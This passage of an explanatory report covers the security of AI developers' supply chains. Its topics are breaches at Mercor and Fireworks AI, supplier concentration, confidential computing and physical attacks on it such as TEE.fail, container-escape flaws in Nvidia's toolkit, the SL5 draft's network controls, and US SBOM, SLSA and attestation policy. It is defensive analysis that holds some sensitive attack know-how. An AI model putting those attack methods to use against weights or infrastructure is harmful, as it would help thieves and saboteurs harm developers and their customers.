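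No independent party has publicly confirmed the companies' own accounts. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm both times, which makes its findings more credible, but OpenAI still had reason to describe the damage as narrowly as it honestly could. A company with incomplete logs could also find "no evidence" of access that did happen.

### Training secrets at a shared supplier

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to produce training data for AI developers. It said it was "one of thousands" of companies hit through LiteLLM in March, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite* breaks this down into 939GB of source code, a 211GB user database and about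 three terabytes of recorded interviews.

Mercor has not confirmed a theft of that size. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that TechCrunch examined a sample that referred to Slack messages and included videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Fortune reported that customers' datasets and details of confidential AI projects might also have leaked.

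Mercor's customers include Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta suspended its work with the company, OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, Google assessed the damage, and Anthropic did not comment. No public evidence shows that the thieves obtained any of these developers' training methods. But instructions for contractors can reveal what a developer wants its model to learn and how it judges answers, and Mercor had such information from four competing developers.

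### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then occurred at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers.

Fireworks had two breaches in October 2026. It discovered the first on 6 October and blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, then used that access on 24 October to reach the machines. Greig reports they got "datasets and other AI-related data". Inc. Russia says Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised information. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying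 Bloomberg, mentions "partially created" models but connects them with the first breach.

If Inc. Russia is right, this is the first time a company has publicly acknowledged that attackers reached model weights. It would still be unclear whether the attackers copied the weights and whose weights they were. Fireworks specialises in open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so the secret weights would probably be customers' modified versions. Their theft would harm those customers, but it would be much less serious than the theft of a leading developer's most capable model. No theft of that kind has yet been publicly confirmed.

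The breach also affected Fireworks' customers. Inc. Russia reports that the attacker obtained a key that Cursor, an AI coding tool maker, had given Fireworks. He then used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious extension.

Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI accuses people linked to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using thousands of accounts to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models to train another model. This technique, called distillation, can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. The complaint does not concern a supply-chain compromise, and OpenAI said Moonshot had not hacked its systems.

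### What this implies about quieter operations

These attackers did little to stay hidden. TeamPCP's code crashed its victims' machines in March. In May, on some machines in Israel or Iran, the malware in the Mistral package had a one-in-six chance of playing sound at full volume and then deleting every file it could reach. The group advertised stolen code and offered a $1,000 prize for infecting more packages.

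The attackers did show some skill, however. If the May malware could not contact its command server, it searched public messages on GitHub for a new address signed by the attackers. The security company Hunt.io first saw two of the group's servers running in November 2025, about four months before the March attacks, and thinks the group left them idle to give them a clean history.

Criminals and a North Korean group have therefore run code on employees' devices at two leading AI developers and in one developer's signing process. A more capable state could surely do the same. North Korea's involvement also shows that a state can carry out attacks that are this easy to notice. In August 2026, Amazon linked North Korean hackers to major attacks on open-source software (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

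A state may find the weights harder to steal, because an employee's laptop may have no access to the servers that hold them. OpenAI and Mistral say the attackers did not get close to the weights. But this is weak evidence that the defences around the weights work, because the attackers probably weren't trying to reach them. Their malware collected whatever credentials it found, and OpenAI was probably one of many victims.

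A minimum package age of one week would have kept out every malicious package described here, because other people found each of them within a week. It would not have kept out stealthier attacks such as the xz backdoor, which was public for about five weeks before it was discovered, or SUNBURST, which went unnoticed for more than eight months.

A public package has drawbacks for a spy. Everyone who downloads a given file gets the same code, and security companies examine new releases within minutes. A spy targeting only one AI developer would have to hide both the backdoor and the code that recognises the target from those companies and all the other users.

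A spy may not need to take that risk, because criminals have already stolen material he can use. Hudson Rock obtained the archive from the March attack, and an intelligence service presumably could too. Any state could easily afford TeamPCP's price for the alleged Mistral code. If the owner of a stolen key never replaced it, a spy could use it to log in as an employee without installing any malware, and the original theft would look like ordinary crime.

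The lack of public reports of stolen weights is also weaker evidence against theft than it may seem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen a leading developer's weights. If such a theft had a 90 percent chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower her estimate to about 9 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance, her estimate should fall to about 47 percent. The true chance is unknown, but what RAND's experts said about unpublicised state operations suggests that it is closer to 10 percent than to 90.

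## AI developers' dependence on a few chip, cloud and framework suppliers

Most known attacks on AI developers have reached laptops and build machines, which may have no access to model weights. But a model can't run unless its weights pass through the products of the companies that design, build and host AI servers. Only a handful of companies do each of these jobs, and the leading developers rely on many of the same ones.

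### Who supplies the leading developers

Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report. Its competitors include AMD and Google, which designs its chips with Broadcom. Amazon has its own chip, Trainium. A developer can choose among several designs, but all of these companies rely on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to make their most advanced chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and holds the weights while a model runs.

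Dell, Supermicro, HPE and several Taiwanese manufacturers assemble the chips into servers. Google and Meta run many servers in their own data centres. OpenAI rents much of its capacity from cloud companies including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents much of its capacity from cloud companies including Amazon and Google.

Most programs for Nvidia chips use CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on them. Many developers build their models with PyTorch, which Meta created and a foundation now oversees. Guo and Tomlinson list alternatives to both, such as ROCm (for AMD chips) and TensorFlow, but a developer that switched would have to rewrite and retest a lot of code.

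Nvidia announced on 3 September that it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Nvidia says the site has more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*.

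Nvidia has also bought SchedMD, which develops Slurm, a program that assigns work to machines in many AI clusters. US Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* adds that they have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment. The inquiry concerns competition and is not evidence of wrongdoing. But any such pressure on customers would also affect security, because more of each data centre would come from one company.

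### What a compromised supplier could do

A supplier, or an attacker inside one, could harm a developer by reading its model weights, copying them to an outside system, altering them, or preventing the developer from using them.

| Layer | Read or copy | Alter | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Read weights in the chip, but need a route out to copy them | Change stored numbers or the results of calculations | Disable chips through firmware or a hidden trigger |
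| TSMC | The same in principle, by changing the circuit it was given | Make circuits that occasionally miscalculate | Stop deliveries |
| Server and firmware makers | Read main memory and send data over the network | Change weights as they load | Shut down or damage servers |
| Cloud hosts | Copy stored files, or read memory while a model runs | Replace stored files | Suspend the account or cut the power |
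| CUDA and PyTorch | Read and send out weights, which this code handles directly | Change weights during training or loading | Crash every job |
| Hugging Face | Copy private models that customers store there | Swap a model, dataset or library that a developer downloads | Withdraw files |

A compromise through a cloud provider is more likely than one through a chip foundry. A foundry would have to add working circuits to someone else's design without disturbing the rest or failing the designer's tests, while someone who controls a cloud host's administrator account may only need to copy a file. The second breach at Fireworks began at the cloud provider that hosted its development machines.

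Alteration of chips could be particularly hard to notice. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip miscalculates without reporting an error. Many such chips pass the manufacturer's tests, and in the largest data centres some piece of hardware fails every day. An engineer who found a faulty chip would probably just replace it, which is the right response in nearly every case. An attacker could therefore slow down a rival's training with errors that look like ordinary faults, although making a model behave badly in a specific way would take much more control.

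### Fifty suppliers and two layers

Suppose a developer has 50 suppliers, any one of which could give an attacker the weights if compromised, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Halving the 1% rate through stricter vetting would still leave a chance of about 22%. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.

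A second layer of protection helps far more. If an attacker has to get through two independent layers, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. In the 50-supplier case, adding a barrier around all the servers, also with a 1% chance of failing, would cut the risk from 39% to about 0.4%.

This calculation depends on the layers being independent. Suppose instead that both layers contain the same component, and that it accounts for a 0.2% chance of failure out of each layer's 1%. The chance that both layers fail is now roughly

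0.2% + (0.8%)² ≈ 0.21%

This is about 21 times the earlier figure, although each layer is as reliable as before. RAND asks for four independent layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, four independent layers would all fail in one year in 100 million. But if every layer contained the shared component, the chance of them all failing in a given year would be at least 0.2%, whether there were four layers or eight.

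Shared components are common in AI data centres. Servers from two makers may run the same AMI controller firmware, and chips from Nvidia and Google may come from the same TSMC factory. A single administrator may be able to log in to both layers. Attackers make this worse than accidents do because they choose what to break, and a state that has got through one layer will put its best people on the other.

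Using several suppliers makes a developer less likely to be cut off but can make its weights easier to steal. If a developer keeps a full copy of its weights with three cloud companies, each with an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of theft rises to about 3%, because a thief needs only one copy. The chance of losing all three services at once falls to one in a million. A developer worried mainly about theft should therefore keep its weights in as few places as possible. A second supplier helps prevent theft only if the developer combines the two suppliers' products so that an attacker must defeat both.

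### Is concentration good or bad for security?

Relying on a few large suppliers can have security benefits. A large company can afford specialists that a small one can't, and its fixes reach all its users. When researchers exposed Flame, Microsoft could invalidate the forged certificate on Windows machines worldwide within days. Nvidia says it can improve Hugging Face's reliability and safety while keeping the site open, according to MLex's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for nearly $13bln* (2026). Malicious models have got past Hugging Face's scanner, and money and staff from Nvidia could help improve it.

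Sharing a supplier can lower the average number of compromised developers while raising the chance that all of them are compromised together. If five developers each use a different small supplier with a 5% yearly chance of compromise, an average of 0.25 developers are compromised per year, and the chance that all five are compromised in the same year is about one in 3 million. If they all share a large supplier with a 1% yearly chance of compromise, the average falls to 0.05, but the chance that all five are compromised together rises to one in 100.

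The shared supplier is also a more valuable target. If the extra attention from spies raised its risk to 5%, its advantage in average risk would disappear, but the risk of a simultaneous compromise would remain. Large suppliers can also be careless, as Microsoft's forgotten signing key showed. Guo and Tomlinson describe the AI hardware supply chain as "concentrated" and "poorly secured", because demand for chips has pushed companies to develop products quickly.

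Relying on a few suppliers probably makes developers safer from criminals, who look for weakly defended companies, but more vulnerable to states that can spend years attacking one supplier. This dependence is also hard to undo, because no developer can build its own equivalent of TSMC. Developers can ask their suppliers for better protection, and the main example is confidential computing.

### How confidential computing works

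Ordinary encryption protects weights only in storage and on the network. Confidential computing also protects them while a processor is using them, by keeping them inside a protected part of the hardware. On a server with Nvidia GPUs, it works roughly like this:

1. The server's main processor, the CPU, creates a protected virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the server's operating system from reading it.
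2. The CPU and the GPU each produce a signed hardware attestation report.
3. The developer checks both reports. If they match the expected values, it sends the virtual machine the key to decrypt the weights.
4. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on another key. Weights travel between them in encrypted form, so the operating system can pass the data along but can't read it.
5. The GPU decrypts the weights and blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory while it calculates.

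Confidential computing lets a cloud company's administrator run the server without being able to read the model. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was a sensible next step, though RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production in mid-2024. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), industry and government experts ranked it fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security, and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Some of the paper's contributors work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, but that company's disclosed interests are mainly in testing and auditing.

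### What confidential computing leaves exposed

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force working to make RAND's highest security level achievable, points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the CPU's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code. An attacker who breaks the CPU's protection may therefore not have to break the GPU's, so the developer is trusting Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia. Either failure is enough to defeat the protection, so if each has a 1% chance of failing, the combined chance is about 2%.

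Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their security promises. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published one called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's memory and its main board, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Because the CPU encrypted a given value at a given memory address the same way every time, the researchers could recognise repeated values. They used these patterns to recover secret keys, including those that sign attestation reports.

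With those keys, an attacker can forge a report that appears to come from a genuine CPU. The researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, because they could make an unprotected system pass the checks. A developer might then send its weights to a machine whose owner could read them. Two other attacks published that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, used similar devices on an older type of memory.

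This attack requires physical access to a server, which rules out most criminals but not a data-centre technician or an intelligence service that intercepts shipments. The server need not belong to the developer. If the developer checks only that a report comes from a genuine chip, a key taken from any accepted machine might be enough. The developer could block that route by accepting reports only from a list of chips in its own guarded buildings, but this would not protect those machines from the technicians who work on them.

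Thiergart and colleagues also describe what they call a composition attack, in which an attacker could combine operations that the chip permits individually so that together they leak the weights. One possible defense is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls its own memory without trusting the CPU, and its firmware accepts operations only in an approved order. Another is to merge many small operations into a few larger ones and check each for leaks. Nobody knows yet whether this is practical for all the work developers do.

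### Escaping from a container

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one server in containers, which package a program with its files but share the server's operating system. Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakout attacks, in which a program escapes its container and reaches the server or other customers' data. Researchers have found flaws that allow such attacks in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs.

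The security company Wiz disclosed a vulnerability in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit in September 2024, CVE-2024-0132, and another in July 2025, CVE-2025-23266. An attacker could exploit the second with three lines in the file that defines a container. When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program on the server with high privileges. The helper accepted settings from the container, including one that names a library to load first. A malicious container could name its own library, and the helper would run the attacker's code outside the container.

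Nvidia fixed both flaws, and nothing suggests that anyone planted them. But any cloud company that used the affected software and let customers supply their own containers could have exposed those customers to one another. Concentration makes such flaws especially serious, because this software connects containers to the most widely used AI chips. Giving each customer a separate protected virtual machine would limit the damage, because an attacker who escaped a container would still be inside their own virtual machine. A developer that rents whole servers avoids sharing an operating system with other customers, but still has to run the supplier's software.

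Guo and Tomlinson also describe leaks between customers that require no escape. If a GPU's memory isn't properly cleared after one customer's job, the next customer may find data left by the previous one. Researchers have also changed stored values on a GPU with Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses one row of memory until bits in a neighbouring row flip. The changes made a model much less accurate, so an attacker could use Rowhammer to alter weights without being able to read them.

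### What the SL5 draft would require

NIST's work on AI data centres offers little on suppliers so far. Guo and Tomlinson published their analysis as a draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. They leave supply-chain security to a separate project and say the field still lacks established standards. RAND's requirement for SL5 is clear but almost impossible to meet today, because no developer makes all its own hardware and software.

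The task force's draft, published in March 2026, is more practical. It recommends that developers keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, buy from approved lists, and pass their security requirements down to subcontractors. It also recommends X-raying important components and testing a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to check that memory isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. These tests would catch a broken security feature, but probably not a backdoor triggered by a secret input. Many of the draft's supplier rules just refer to older NIST guidance, so they are much less specific than its rules for networks.

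The network rules are more promising because they assume that some supplier may fail:

- **No outside connection.** Developers would train and use their most important models on an air-gapped network, one with no link to the internet or any other external network. Within it, the weights would stay in smaller "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code could run.
- **Two encryptors.** Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a backdoor.
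- **A limit on outgoing data.** Hardware would cap how fast data could leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be useful even if nobody noticed the attempt.

The two encryptors apply the layer arithmetic directly and have the same weakness. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, which seems to allow two brands that contain the same cryptographic chip or software library. A buyer would have to open the devices, or at least get a full list of their components, to check for shared parts.

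The draft sets no figure for the outgoing limit. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second, for example, a thief using the whole connection would need about 185 days to copy them. The same connection could carry about 20,000 words of plain text per second, plenty for a research team to read a model's answers. But a thief might settle for a compressed version a quarter of the size, which would take only 46 days to copy, so the developer would have to set the limit with that version in mind.

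A limit on outgoing data works even if the chips, servers and frameworks behind it are all compromised. The developer must still trust the device that enforces the limit, but can inspect one simple device far more thoroughly than thousands of servers. The limit does little to protect small secrets or prevent sabotage. An air gap would stop an attacker from sending a shutdown command over the internet, but it would not stop a backdoor set to activate on a certain date.

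These rules would also limit how developers sell and train models. A developer could not sell access to a protected model over the internet from the air-gapped network. The draft is meant mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research, which might gain more from using a model internally than from selling it. Each enclave must fit in one building, and larger transfers between enclaves must go by encrypted physical media. Microsoft, by contrast, connects data centres over dedicated fibre so that several sites can train one model together. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make such training infeasible and have asked for other ideas.

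Time is another obstacle, because chip makers must build in the security features before they send a design to the foundry, so developers have to ask for them years ahead. The SL5 Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, but its paper *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may need the highest security levels to start planning supply-chain checks now, and think some measures may need government help.

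### Would any of this stop a top state?

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and easy to live with, and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

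The first view is hard to reconcile with the SVR's intrusions into Microsoft and FireEye. The second is harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't know what the best-funded agencies are able to do, but it seems too strong about copying weights. A state that controls every server in an enclave still can't move 2 terabytes through a one-megabit connection in a week. It would have to compromise the bandwidth limiter, recruit someone to carry out a drive, or wait for months and risk discovery. All of these are possible, but they present real obstacles. The second view is more convincing about sabotage and the theft of ideas.

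Developers have promised much less than the SL5 draft asks for. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for software inventories, careful hardware purchasing and checks that only trusted code and hardware were in use. It also required the company to explain how its models would stay protected in a partner's data centre. But the policy's ASL-3 security standard did not cover states that specifically targeted the company with new methods. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels, so deals with suppliers mostly indirectly. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

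In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. It did not publish the limit, but said it expected to eventually reach a rate low enough to make theft very difficult.

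## US software supply-chain rules and what their checks would have caught

Anthropic limited its outgoing data voluntarily, whereas the US government has tried to make suppliers more secure by using its power as a customer. After the SolarWinds attack, it asked software companies for more and more evidence of how they built their products, then dropped most of those demands in 2025 and early 2026. Each federal agency now decides what evidence to ask for.

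### From an executive order to a signed form

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after FireEye exposed SUNBURST. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), required the government to issue guidance for companies that sell software to agencies. It lists several practices that could have hindered the SolarWinds attackers, such as separate build environments and fewer outside products on the machines where programmers write and build code. Suppliers would also give buyers an SBOM (software bill of materials), a machine-readable list of a product's components. The order gave priority to "critical software", which includes programs that need high privileges, as Orion did. It also called for removing products that broke the new rules from government purchasing lists.

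NIST published version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework in February 2022. The framework covers preparing the organisation, protecting code from tampering, writing software with few flaws and fixing flaws found later. It mostly describes results and lets each company choose its methods. A small firm can therefore follow it as well as Microsoft can, but outsiders have trouble checking whether a company has followed it.

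In September 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to get a supplier attestation before using a vendor's software. A supplier attestation is the vendor's signed statement that it followed specified development practices from the framework. In June 2023, memorandum M-23-16 postponed the deadlines and exempted free open-source software that agencies download themselves.

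CISA released the standard form in March 2024. The signer confirmed that the company separated and protected the environments where it developed and built software, kept records of where its code came from, and used automated tools to look for flaws. A knowingly false answer could be a crime. A vendor could send an approved outside assessor's report instead, but if it signed the form, nobody outside the company had to check the answers.

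### A plan to test the statements, cancelled within five months

Biden tried to fix this in Executive Order 14144, which he signed four days before leaving office. According to the Federal Register's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), some suppliers had committed to good practices but left well-known flaws in their products. So the order would have required vendors to send CISA records supporting their attestations, and CISA would have checked a sample of the attestations against those records. The national cyber director would have published the results, naming the vendors, and could have referred failures to the attorney general.

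The order also acknowledged that secure development practices "are not sufficient" against determined states with ample resources.

President Trump cancelled the testing plan on 6 June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). The order kept an update to NIST's framework, but the new text omits the sentence about states. Many of the January order's projects had never started, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025). CISA never ran the testing programme, so nobody knows how many vendors would have failed.

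OMB withdrew the attestation requirement itself on 23 January 2026. Its memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set security policies that fit their own risks. Agencies may still use CISA's form and may contractually require vendors to provide a current SBOM on request. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the effect as a move from uniform requirements to separate ones at each agency.

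CISA has continued to publish voluntary guidance. On 30 July 2026 it released advice on open-source software, recommending that agencies formally review a tool before adopting it. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*, reports that the guide cites xz and covers open AI models. Order 14144 had called for recommendations on open-source software by May 2025.

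### What an SBOM lists

The US Commerce Department set the first minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM) in 2021. CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced them on 29 July 2026 with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The new fields include each component's hash and licence, and whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build.

An entry for the infected xz library on a Debian system might look like this in CycloneDX, one of the two common formats:

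```
"components": [{
  "bom-ref": "liblzma5",
  "type": "library",
  "name": "liblzma5",
  "version": "5.6.1-1",
  "purl": "pkg:deb/debian/liblzma5@5.6.1-1",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(64 digits)"}]
}],
"dependencies": [
  {"ref": "libsystemd0", "dependsOn": ["liblzma5"]}
]
```

The "purl" line is a standard identifier that other programs can look up. The last lines record that systemd's library needs liblzma. The hash is that of the infected file. The information is accurate, but it doesn't reveal the backdoor.

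The entry becomes useful once somebody has found the backdoor. On the day Freund published his findings, a company with SBOMs for all its products could have searched them for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 in minutes, without asking every vendor. CISA wants SBOMs to include dependencies of dependencies, which matters here because the SSH server loaded liblzma only indirectly.

A search like this works only if the lists are complete. Help Net Security's *Software supply chains are heading for a transparency test* (2026) reports that 62% of respondents to a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found a high degree of completeness quite or extremely difficult to achieve. Many also had trouble getting SBOMs from their suppliers. Suppose 40 of a company's products contain an infected library, and each product's list has an independent 5% chance of omitting it. The chance that the company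 misses at least one product is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

The 2026 version adds a field for the author's digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered the list since the author signed it. The minimum elements do not cover checking whether the list is accurate, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026).

### Build records and repeated builds

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary scheme for protecting the build process. Google proposed it in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it. It relies on build records, called provenance.

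At build level 1, the vendor only has to supply provenance, a record of how the software was built, and could put anything in it. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a programmer can't simply write a false one on her laptop. At level 3, the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps its signing key out of reach of the code it is building. A customer checks that the hash in the record matches the file, that the expected service signed the record, and that the source code came from the vendor's real repository.

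Level 3 also forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build will use, as the attackers did at TanStack. A customer who checked the signature on TanStack's provenance but not the security of its build service would have accepted the infected packages.

SLSA's build levels do not cover malicious changes to the source code. SLSA now has separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two people to approve each change.

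Reproducible builds let other people make the kind of comparison that SolarWinds now makes internally. If two people build the same source code S with the same tools T, they should get identical programs, so

H(build₁(S, T)) = H(build₂(S, T))

where H is the hash function. A backdoor added on only one of the two machines changes one of the hashes. Ordinary builds often differ for innocent reasons, because a compiler may record the date or the name of a folder. Programmers have to remove these differences first, and compare the programs before signing them.

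Comparing builds from two machines is practical for a lot of software. Debian's volunteers can reproduce well over 90 percent of its packages, and the makers of Tor Browser, a privacy tool, have used the method since 2013. Outsiders don't have the source code for closed products like Orion, so the vendor or an auditor has to do the comparison. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor if both machines use the same infected compiler, because both builds will contain it.

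### The checks applied to five cases

The table assumes that the supplier really used each check and that somebody looked at the result.

| Case | SBOM | Supplier attestation | SLSA build level 3 | Reproducible builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Little help with the clean-up | Nothing by itself | Might have prevented it | Would have detected it |
| 3CX | Might have detected one altered file | Nothing by itself | Might have prevented it | Would probably have detected it |
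| Juniper | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing if the change was in the repository | Nothing if the change was in the repository |
| xz | Would have sped up the clean-up | Nothing | Might have prevented the version Jia Tan used | Would have detected it if one build started from the repository |
| Intercepted server | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Might have helped detect replaced firmware |

SUNBURST was inside one of Orion's own components, so an SBOM would have listed that component correctly. Customers mainly needed to know which of their machines ran Orion, which an ordinary product inventory would have shown. In the 3CX app, the attackers hid code in a copy of a Microsoft library. A customer with a list of hashes could have noticed that 3CX's copy differed from Microsoft's, but few customers compare every file in every update.

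An attestation could have helped at SolarWinds or 3CX only if signing it had led the company to improve its security. An executive who has to attest that the company uses separate build environments may ask the engineers whether they exist. At 3CX, an honest answer might have led the company to set up its dedicated build environment before the attack instead of afterwards. xz had no supplier to sign an attestation, because distributions downloaded it free from volunteers.

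Build level 3 would have made the SolarWinds attack harder, because SUNSPOT had to stay on the build server from one build to the next, and a level 3 service gives each build a fresh environment. The attackers would have had to compromise the service that creates those environments. The SVR may have been able to do that, so the evidence supports only the claim that level 3 might have prevented the attack.

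In the xz attack, a hosted service that built the release archive from the repository would have left out Jia Tan's altered script. He could still have put the script in the repository, where others would have been more likely to notice it.

Juniper is the hardest case for these checks. If the intruder changed Q in the repository, every build would have contained the new constant, and every provenance record would have correctly identified the repository as the source. Requiring a second person to approve each change might have stopped the intruder, unless they could bypass the approval system. If the intruder changed the code only on the release server, as Bloomberg's account may imply, comparing the release with a separate build from the repository would have revealed the change.

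None of the four checks covers what happens to a server in transit. Reproducible builds can help a little, because a buyer who can rebuild the firmware knows what value hardware attestation should report without trusting the vendor's figure. But few server makers publish the source code needed to do this. M-26-05 offers agencies the option of using a hardware bill of materials, which is the closest thing to an SBOM for equipment. An inspector could check a circuit board against that list for extra parts.

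### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

Before the attack, SolarWinds had posted a "Security Statement" on its website that resembled an attestation. It described strong passwords, controlled access and secure development. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investor-protection law, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The SEC alleged that employees' internal messages contradicted the statement and that SolarWinds had misled investors.

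Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He rejected the claims about how SolarWinds described the attack after discovering it. He also rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity broke a law on accounting controls, because he read that law as covering financial accounting. He let the fraud claims about the Security Statement continue.

The SEC dropped those claims too on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds and Brown had denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

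The 2024 ruling still suggests that a company can face a fraud case over false security claims on its website. But the case took two years and ended without a trial, so it will probably do little to deter executives from signing optimistic statements. A false statement to a federal customer may carry more risk. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle the Justice Department's claims that it had sold agencies products with security weaknesses.

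### Whether the rules were worth having

Supporters of the rules point to the US government's buying power. It spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and few large vendors want to lose that business. Since vendors normally sell the same product to everyone, a change they make for the government also reaches private customers. Supporters also cite the Log4Shell vulnerability. Many organisations spent days finding out which of their products contained the flawed logging library, and complete SBOMs would have shortened that search.

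In M-26-05, OMB says the 2022 rules imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes," put compliance ahead of real security spending, and ignored insecure hardware. Contractors had also complained. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the attestation had created some uncertainty.

OMB is right about hardware, since neither an SBOM nor the attestation form would have revealed an intercepted server. "Unproven" is also fair, because nobody has published evidence that attestations reduced the number of break-ins. The tests in the January 2025 order would have produced some of that evidence, but the administration cancelled them before its OMB complained of the lack of proof.

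The paperwork may not shrink. If each of the 24 largest agencies writes its own questionnaire, a vendor that sells to all of them will have to answer 24 instead of one. Agencies with good security staff could ask better questions than those on the old form, but agencies without such staff may ask very little.

The government and its vendors have concentrated on documents, which are easy to require and file. Comparing independent builds would have done more to catch the SolarWinds compromise and probably the 3CX one, but Order 14028 did not require it. Such comparisons take more work, particularly for old products whose builds no one has tried to reproduce. The government could have started by asking for them from the few vendors whose products run with high privileges across many agencies.

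### What applies to AI developers

An AI company that sells to a federal agency has to meet the terms the agency sets in the contract. OMB advises agencies that want a software bill of materials (SBOM) for a cloud platform to ask for one that covers the software running in production. That list can go out of date quickly because AI tools like LiteLLM change often.

Defence contractors may soon face stricter rules. Section 1513 of the defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The section covers supply chains, tampering and theft. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems, so it can apply to cloud providers. It explicitly includes source code, training methods and model weights among the systems' components. For the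 most capable systems, the strictest rules must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

The Pentagon also has to weigh those benefits against any slowdown in AI development. The act required a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for finishing the framework. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the framework, once finished, will reach contractors through the Pentagon's purchasing regulations and its existing certification programme. That programme requires outside assessments for many contractors, which would make it stronger than CISA's form.

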